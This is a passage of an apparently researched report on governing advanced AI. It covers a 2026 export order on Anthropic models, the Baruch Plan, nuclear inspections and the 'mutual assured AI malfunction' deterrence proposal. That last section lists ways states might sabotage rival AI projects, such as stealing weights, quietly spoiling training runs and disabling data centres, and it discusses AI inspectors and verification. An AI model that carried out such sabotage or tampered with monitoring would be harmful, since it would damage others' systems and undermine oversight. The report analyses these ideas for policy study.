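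Kalash is more worried about what the companies would get in return. A government that owns part of an AI company may be slower to investigate it, enforce competition law against it or hold it liable for harm. He suspects that a company could buy this protection with as little as a few per cent of its shares. The result could be a more familiar kind of monopoly, in which officials protect a favoured company from competitors while it sells to anyone who can pay. He would put any public stake in an independent fund with limited or no voting rights, kept apart from the ministries that regulate and buy AI.

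### Temporary withholding and lasting exclusion

Most of the evidence about access concerns one family of models, and the dates are fairly clear.

| Period in 2026 | Selected organisations | General public |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 9 June | Mythos Preview | No access |
| 9 to 12 June | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| 12 to 26 June | Mythos 5 suspended | Fable 5 suspended |
| 26 June to 1 July | Mythos 5, for some US organisations | Fable 5 suspended |
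| From 1 July | Mythos 5, for a growing list | Fable 5 |

The public could use a model of this class for only about three of the 85 days from 7 April to 1 July. Someone who expects a few insiders to keep advanced AI to themselves could point to that, and to the fact that a company's executives and a small number of officials decided it. Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Unreleased models found the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December.

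Yet 85 days is a short time, and the public did get Fable. More than a billion people use AI, and Anthropic said that hundreds of millions had Fable 5 when the order came. There was also little secrecy, whereas the Manhattan Project allowed neither public announcements nor public criticism. Anthropic announced Mythos before most people could use it, and criticised the export order within hours of receiving it.

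Open-weight models make lasting exclusion harder still. The best of them trail the best commercial models by months, and Lutnick could not have recalled one that people around the world had already downloaded. But that gap is measured against models the public can already use. If open-weight models were six months behind those, and companies kept their newest models to themselves for three months, anyone relying on open weights would be nine months behind the companies. Outsiders usually can't tell when a company first had a model, so the nine weeks between the Mythos preview and Fable are a minimum estimate of how far the public was behind the company.

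Withholding a model is more likely to be temporary if someone has said what would end it. Anthropic held Mythos back because of the specific danger of hacking, and released a version once it had safeguards it trusted. OpenAI announced from the start that its limited preview would last weeks. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice" and came with a procedure for seeking a licence, but no public criteria for lifting the order. It ended quickly because Anthropic and the government reached an agreement, but the order's terms would have allowed it to last for years.

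One form of exclusion continued after June. A few selected organisations have Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, and everyone else has Fable, the guarded version. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, because Fable does nearly everything that Mythos does outside cybersecurity. But it gives the selected organisations, which Anthropic and the government chose together, cybersecurity abilities that their competitors and critics lack. There is a good safety reason for this restriction, but it has no set end date.

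It was also partly an accident that the shutdown was worldwide, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it had been able to, Americans would have kept both models and foreigners would have lost them, which is much closer to a national monopoly. That arrangement would also have been easier to sustain, because the Americans who complained to Congress and the press would have had less reason to. If AI companies now build reliable identity checks so that the next order does not shut them down, they will make a long exclusion of foreigners more practical.

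## The Baruch Plan of 1946

Lutnick's order of June 2026 was meant to keep an American technology from foreigners. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, it proposed nearly the opposite. Through the financier Bernard Baruch, it offered at the United Nations to give up its bombs and hand its atomic plants to an international authority if every other country accepted the same controls first. This was the first attempt to stop an arms race in a new weapon before a second country had it, and it had failed by the end of the year.

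The idea of international control predated the atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk. That September two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, which proved about right. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, then asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose to the commission.

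### Owning the dangerous plants

Acheson's committee gave the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large government power company, chaired the group. The others were Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, the chemical firm Monsanto and General Electric. They finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in under eight weeks.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first tried to design an inspection system for a world in which countries promised not to make bombs but could otherwise develop atomic energy as they liked. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* explains why they unanimously gave this up. Work on atomic power and work on bombs largely overlap, so a country doing the first could easily switch to the second. Guarding against that at a single uranium enrichment plant might take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as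 meters and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a "dreary task". Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the science, and might not recognise a factory that used an unfamiliar process.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report's main concern was rivalry between countries. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too, and foreign inspectors questioning its citizens would make the suspicion worse.

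The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb fuel, and it would do its own research, including on explosives. Countries could still run power stations and laboratories under licence. Inspectors would remain, but their job would be much simpler. They would not have to work out whether a country's enrichment plant was for peaceful purposes, because only the Authority could enrich uranium and any national plant would be a violation. The consultants wanted such "danger signals" to come early enough for other countries to respond. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that nobody would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil.

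All this depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, the problem would be vastly harder.

The plan also depended partly on the hope that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that made it useless for bombs, so that countries could safely have it. The State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release, shows that this idea raised enough questions for Groves to call Manhattan Project scientists together within two weeks of publication. Denaturing did not work out, and without it far more of the industry would have counted as dangerous.

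The consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, pointed out that the country would not have to stop even when the Authority opened. But the consultants expected the United States to give up nearly all its advantages within some years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that the American monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway, and that international control would only make this happen sooner.

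### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch in March, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch was 75, had served several presidents, and refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the Authority but, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left mining and refining to private industry.

Baruch's main change concerned enforcement. The consultants had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*. Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators. He also wanted to suspend the veto that lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions, so that none of them could protect itself from punishment.

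Baruch presented the plan on 14 June, telling the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The speech was well received, but delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", as Time's *International* reported. Acheson also thought it was pointless, because punishing a great power for building bombs would probably mean war, and countries willing to fight one would not wait for the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was vital, which made it hard for him to drop.

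The order of the plan's steps mattered more. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, quoted Baruch's terms to his government. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after countries had agreed on a system of control, put it into operation and set up punishments. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have walked away halfway through with the information and all its bombs.

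Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order on 19 June. Countries would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators. Only the United States had atomic weapons, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

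| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | Each country |
| When US bombs go | At a late stage, with no date | After controls are working | Within three months |
| Who punishes violators | Not mentioned | The UN, with no veto | National courts, and the Security Council with its veto |

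In July Gromyko told a committee of the Commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. He said that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. The Soviet position softened in the autumn. A scientific adviser, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. But these bodies would belong to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

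On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted to approve a report containing Baruch's main proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that Gromyko objected to the report because it put control outside the Security Council, weakened the veto and did not make the ban on weapons the first step. The two sides had differed on much the same points in June. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks continued without result until 1948, when the United States proposed suspending the Commission's work, and the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952. The United States and the Soviet Union had both worked on bombs throughout this period.

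### Why it failed

The simplest explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, David Holloway examines cables from Stalin's files. They show Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paying close attention to the wording of Soviet proposals, but Holloway does not conclude from this that they thought agreement was possible or even desirable. The two men also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped them do so. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either.

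Good evidence supports the second half of that remark too. American officials had a shrinking army and wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Many also thought it would help them in diplomacy. They were in no hurry to bargain it away because they expected the monopoly to last. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, Groves was still comparing American and Soviet industry to an automobile and an oxcart. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch presented the plan, the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control, and that it negotiated after that for propaganda.

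Even two sincere governments would have had trouble agreeing on which step came first. If the United States gave up its bombs before inspections began, it would lose its main weapon without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own. If inspections came first, the Soviet Union would reveal the location of its mines and laboratories to a country that could bomb them. This was a reasonable worry. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviets had a bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Smaller steps might have reduced the danger, but only one country had bombs, so the two had no equal concessions to exchange.

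Inspection also frightened Stalin for domestic reasons, because he ran a closed society and did not want foreigners travelling around it asking questions. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue more generally that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme in 1946 that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

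Most historians who have worked in the archives believe that Stalin would have refused any form of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. Success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or two evenly matched powers. However, the evidence is thinner on the Soviet side, and Washington never offered Stalin an early halt to bomb production. The Soviet crash programme to build a bomb is therefore better evidence of his attitude to international control than his refusal of Baruch's terms.

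### What it suggests about AI

The Baruch Plan's failure gives a good deal of support to people who think a ban on advanced AI is hopeless. The atomic bomb was frightening, the public had seen what it did to two cities, and the plan won ten of twelve votes, but the arms race went ahead. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) expects some states to reject strict monitoring of autonomous weapons, as the Soviet Union did for atomic weapons in 1946. He thinks non-proliferation, which would still let a few countries develop autonomous weapons, may be more realistic.

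Others blame the terms more than the idea. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Among these works, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviets rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it does the same for whoever is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea because AI may need an equally ambitious solution. The blogger behind Signore Galilei suspects, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), that narrower measures would have a better chance than one powerful authority.

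Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case, and that its outcome is less informative than how people behaved along the way. They find it remarkable how far the proposals got. Influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up, and a plan to do so became official policy. This is evidence against the claim that whoever gets a decisive technology first will inevitably keep it, but not strong evidence, because Baruch's version would have let the United States keep its bombs until everyone else had complied.

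The chance also passed quickly. Byrnes took a plan for sharing atomic knowledge to Moscow in December 1945. By March 1946, the discovery of a Soviet spy ring, a quarrel over Soviet troops in Iran and Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech had soured relations, and by summer the Americans were no longer negotiating in earnest. Less than a year had passed since Hiroshima, and officials had spent much of it working out what to propose. If a disaster or a frightening demonstration of AI created a similar opening, governments would have a better chance of using it if somebody had already drafted the agreement.

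The two cases differ greatly. In 1946 the American government owned the plants that the Authority would have taken over. Private companies build frontier AI, and they would have to give up a business as well as a weapon. AI's closest equivalent to uranium is advanced chips, which have many ordinary uses. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) makes the related point that atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. By the consultants' reasoning, AI is somewhere between uranium and clay, and closer to uranium for as long as the most capable systems need huge data centres.

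By 1946, Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do, whereas the worst fears about superintelligence rest on arguments about a system that does not exist. Zaidi and Dafoe also observe that extra bombs add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A leader in AI might therefore be even less willing to stop.

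An AI agreement would be easier in one respect, because the quarrel over who should disarm first arose from the United States already having bombs. If governments agreed to ban superintelligence before anyone built it, no country would have a system to surrender, and the leading country would give up only its head start. That country would still have to admit inspectors, who might learn how its best models work or where its data centres are vulnerable.

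Allowing only an international authority to run the largest AI data centres would repeat the consultants' solution, since any national data centre above a certain size would itself be a violation. The authority would also be a monopoly, so it would matter a great deal who controlled it. Skobeltsyn, who wanted Moscow to take inspection more seriously, expected the Atomic Development Authority to be American in practice. The Chinese government could reasonably suspect the same of an AI authority that the United States designed.

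## Nuclear non-proliferation: inspections, withdrawals and air strikes

After the plan to abolish the atomic bomb failed in 1946, governments settled for the smaller aim of keeping more countries from getting one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade every other member to acquire any. It is the longest test of such a rule so far.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a bomb before 1967. The other members promise not to make or accept nuclear weapons, and agree to inspections. In return, they may develop civilian nuclear power with help from countries that already have it. The five promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards giving up their own weapons, but the treaty sets no deadline. A member can leave on three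 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. About 190 countries have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, so they did not violate the treaty by building the bomb.

### How inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, carries out inspections that resemble an audit. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh containers, take samples, measure radiation, and leave cameras and seals behind. They then check that the opening stock, plus deliveries, minus shipments, equals the closing stock.

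The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb in time for other governments to respond. It sets that amount at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Measurement error makes this hard at a large plant. If a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 10 kg could seem to be missing when nobody has taken any, or a thief could take enough for a bomb without the measurements revealing it. This is partly why the agency uses cameras and seals.

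This kind of audit covers only what a country declares. Iraq joined the NPT early. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors while its scientists secretly enriched uranium at other sites, partly with an inefficient electromagnetic method from the Manhattan Project. Inspectors found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material, but only in countries that accept it.

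### Fewer bombs than people feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted" by the thought that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Nine countries have them today: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built bombs and gave them up, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. States had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as Max More said in 2000, but they had slowed it far more than Kennedy expected.

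It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and many countries that could have built a bomb never much wanted one. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their programmes. Inspections probably helped by giving countries some evidence that their neighbours were not building bombs either.

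South Africa shows that a country can give up working nuclear weapons and prove it. It secretly built six bombs while outside the treaty, took them apart around 1990, joined the treaty in 1991 and told the public about the bombs in 1993. Because the government opened its records, inspectors could compare the uranium its plant had produced with the uranium it declared. South Africa had its own reasons to disarm, since the Soviet threat had faded and the white government was preparing to give up power.

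Inspectors caught North Korea misreporting its plutonium production 14 years before it tested a bomb, but other governments found no way to stop it. It told inspectors in 1992 that it had extracted plutonium from reactor fuel only once, but their samples showed that it had done so several times. It then refused to let them into two waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, when the Americans accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

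Libya, also a member, bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Western intelligence agencies, not the inspectors, discovered this. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, gave up the programme in December 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korean officials said that Libya had been tricked into disarming. NATO intervened for other reasons, but a government considering disarmament could still conclude that the rewards might not last.

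Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. It says its nuclear programme is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. In 2015 it agreed to limit enrichment and accept close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and inspectors measured the growing stockpile. Monitoring showed whether Iran was complying, but it could not make either government keep to the deal.

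### Limits on the largest arsenals

The five recognised nuclear powers have not disarmed, but the two largest have made deep cuts. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly all American or Soviet. Senator Edward Markey, in an article summarised by the news site Lebanon24, credits treaties with helping to cut the two arsenals by about 88%, to roughly 4,000 weapons each. The end of the Cold War also contributed by giving both countries less reason to want so many.

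The last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

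President Trump wants a treaty that includes China. China refuses because its arsenal, about 600 weapons by Markey's figures, is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Russia and the United States therefore have no binding limit on their arsenals, although most other countries still keep their promise not to have nuclear weapons.

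### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal that leaves them equally safe for less money. Such deals are rare, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a country could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. According to the paper, countries refuse to do this because what inspectors learn could help an enemy attack, a danger the Soviet Union faced in 1946.

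A deal can therefore work only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected country can safely allow, no deal is possible.

Some invented numbers show how the first condition works. Suppose a country gains 10 from a deal and loses that gain if its rival catches it cheating. Secret work costs 1 a year and has a 10% chance each year of producing a weapon worth 50, so a year of cheating brings an expected gain of 4. If the rival notices the secret work with probability *q* and always notices a finished weapon, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*q*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when *q* reaches about 33%. If the work instead has a 20% chance of success each year, *q* has to reach about 88%, so a technology that can be developed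 quickly needs much closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs make less difference to a country already facing a hundred. New START could tolerate some uncertainty for this reason. A ban on superintelligence would be a limit of zero on something that might develop fast, so it would need very good monitoring.

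Agreements between the world wars fit the theory. Naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They failed to limit air forces because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but Britain feared they would discover how weak its defences were. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers could have made land forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, though the economic cost would have been enormous. Similarly, a broad limit on computing would be easier to check than a ban on one kind of AI research, but it would give up more of AI's benefits.

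Better technology sometimes made a deal possible. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but limited their missile launchers in 1972, by which time satellites could count the silos. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by a 1987 treaty, so both sides needed inspectors. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their weapons factories. The final arrangement included a sensor at a factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

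#### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors anyway, and American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams.

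Saddam needed to hide the sites inspectors most needed to see, because they were also tied to his personal security. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also ran his bodyguard. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

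American suspicion was also reasonable. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected. By 2002, American intelligence agencies mostly presumed that Iraq was still pursuing weapons, because they expected it to hide the evidence.

Coe and Vaynman go further than the evidence when they conclude that without this conflict between openness and safety, the United States could have confirmed that Iraq had disarmed, and the 2003 war would not have happened. Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002, they visited palaces and found no active programme, and the United States invaded four months later. The theory explains well why Iraq obstructed inspectors, but the American government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

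### Bombs and computer worms

Governments that stop trusting inspections sometimes use force. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. This blocked one way for Iraq to make plutonium. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack reduced the immediate danger and increased the later one, because it turned a hesitant effort into a determined, secret enrichment programme, which inspectors missed.

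Israel had better results in Syria, where it bombed a secret reactor in 2007 that the government never rebuilt. Syria had no large nuclear industry to fall back on, and its government was soon fighting a civil war.

Sabotage can also damage a nuclear program without air strikes. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the controls of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings, and probably wrecked about 1,000 of some 9,000. Estimates of the delay range from very little to about two years, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010. Nobody died and no war followed, which is the main argument for this kind of attack.

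### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set back Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The length of the delay depends partly on what happened to Iran's uranium, which nobody outside Iran knows.

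The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Bombs normally use about 90%, but most of the work of enriching uranium to that level is done by the time it reaches 60%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are the fissile isotope. Reaching 60% means removing about 988 of the other 993 atoms, and reaching 90% means removing only about four more. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

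Inspectors should check such uranium every month but have not seen Iran's stockpile since the attack. They have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant just before the strikes, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in a network of tunnels. The bombing destroyed most of the known equipment but also left outsiders unable to track the uranium. If Iran has a small hidden plant, losing track of the uranium could matter more than destroying the equipment.

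More attacks on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. An interim deal between the United States and Iran led Grossi to say in June that inspections would resume, Pandey (2026) reported in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. By late November inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on 17 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The American naval blockade was still in place in early December, Global Times reported in *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026).

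Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out largely match those Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the IAEA probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said Iran would not accept being bombed while also facing demands for unrestricted access, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. Iranian diplomats also said that inspectors' information could help attackers choose targets. The Jewish Press' editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) calls these reasons excuses and argues that openness is Iran's surest protection. Iraq's experience makes Iran's fear credible, but a government hiding a bomb programme would give the same reasons.

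The attacks have also strengthened the case inside Iran for leaving the NPT. A member of parliament said in October that colleagues had signed ten withdrawal bills, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's summary of an article by Hossein Mousavian, a former diplomat who wants Iran to stay. Mousavian argues that if Iran left and started building a bomb, it could be attacked again before the bomb was ready. North Korea left and armed itself without being attacked, but Iran's enemies have already shown that they will strike.

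### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to restrain AI as well. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI company Scale AI.

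A country that built superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger them anyway. Rivals would therefore have good reason to wreck the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would gain little by starting. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers already deter each other in this way, and that this requires only a shared understanding, not a treaty. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and nobody could verify compliance. They also think satellites would spot an American crash programme in the desert, which would be an obvious target.

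They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a company's internal messages and hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power supply |
| Physical attack | Bombing a data centre or its power station |
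| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

A government might try to protect its project by putting the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues say this would take three to five times as long to build, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would make the data centre very hard to expand. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could make threats during the years of construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit defences against missiles.

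#### Could a rival tell in time?

An AI project may become dangerous without looking any different from outside, whereas a missile launch is easy to detect. The same chips can serve customers and train a new model on the same day. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about AI that does all of its own research, which could begin in a data centre that is already running. Governments would attack ordinary businesses if they set the threshold for a strike too low, and would act too late if they set it too high.

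The paper replies that spying on AI companies is easy, because one unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most of them. It also expects the threat of sabotage to push governments into accepting inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a chatbot service. Iran, however, has kept inspectors out since June 2025 because it fears attack. The United States and China might behave differently if each could threaten the other equally, but openness would still conflict with safety.

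Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could ease this conflict by examining code on site and reporting only whether the project complies with the rules. The factory sensor in the 1987 treaty did something similar for missiles, but it only had to recognise a missile type, while an AI inspector would have to judge unfamiliar research. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

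#### Would it stay limited?

Osirak, Natanz and the Syrian reactor all belonged to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and nobody has bombed North Korea's programme since that country tested a weapon. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, attacking a data centre belonging to either would be far riskier than any of the strikes on Iran.

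Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means, rely on cyberattacks where possible, and build data centres away from cities. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways, which they regard as useful cover for quiet sabotage. The danger is that a government under pressure could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate.

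The attacks least likely to start a war may be too weak to deter anyone. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by two years at most, and by much less according to some estimates. A company that keeps spare copies of its model could recover from a spoiled training run in weeks or months. Attacks that would cause a long delay could start a war.

#### What if there is no single target?

Bombing Osirak partly worked because Iraq had only one such reactor. If developers learned to train a frontier model across dozens of sites, or in several countries, an attacker would have to find and disable many of them. The researchers, their methods and any copies of the weights kept elsewhere would also survive the destruction of the buildings.

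Hendrycks and colleagues rely on computing power remaining scarce and concentrated. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, and they say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. For a later period, when development needs less computing or fewer large sites, they would rely on AI inspectors. Inspections are a weaker safeguard because they require knowing that a site exists and gaining access to it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they want governments to use the time to agree on ways of checking one another.

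## The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Governments had tried to ban gas twice before. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles, have destroyed everything they declared.

| Agreement | What it forbids | What it leaves alone | Who checks |
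|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Projectiles made only to spread poison gas | Other ways of releasing gas, manufacture, stockpiles | Nobody |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Using gas in war | Manufacture and stockpiles | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Using, making or having chemical weapons | Civilian chemicals, tear gas for police | International inspectors |

### Gas in the First World War

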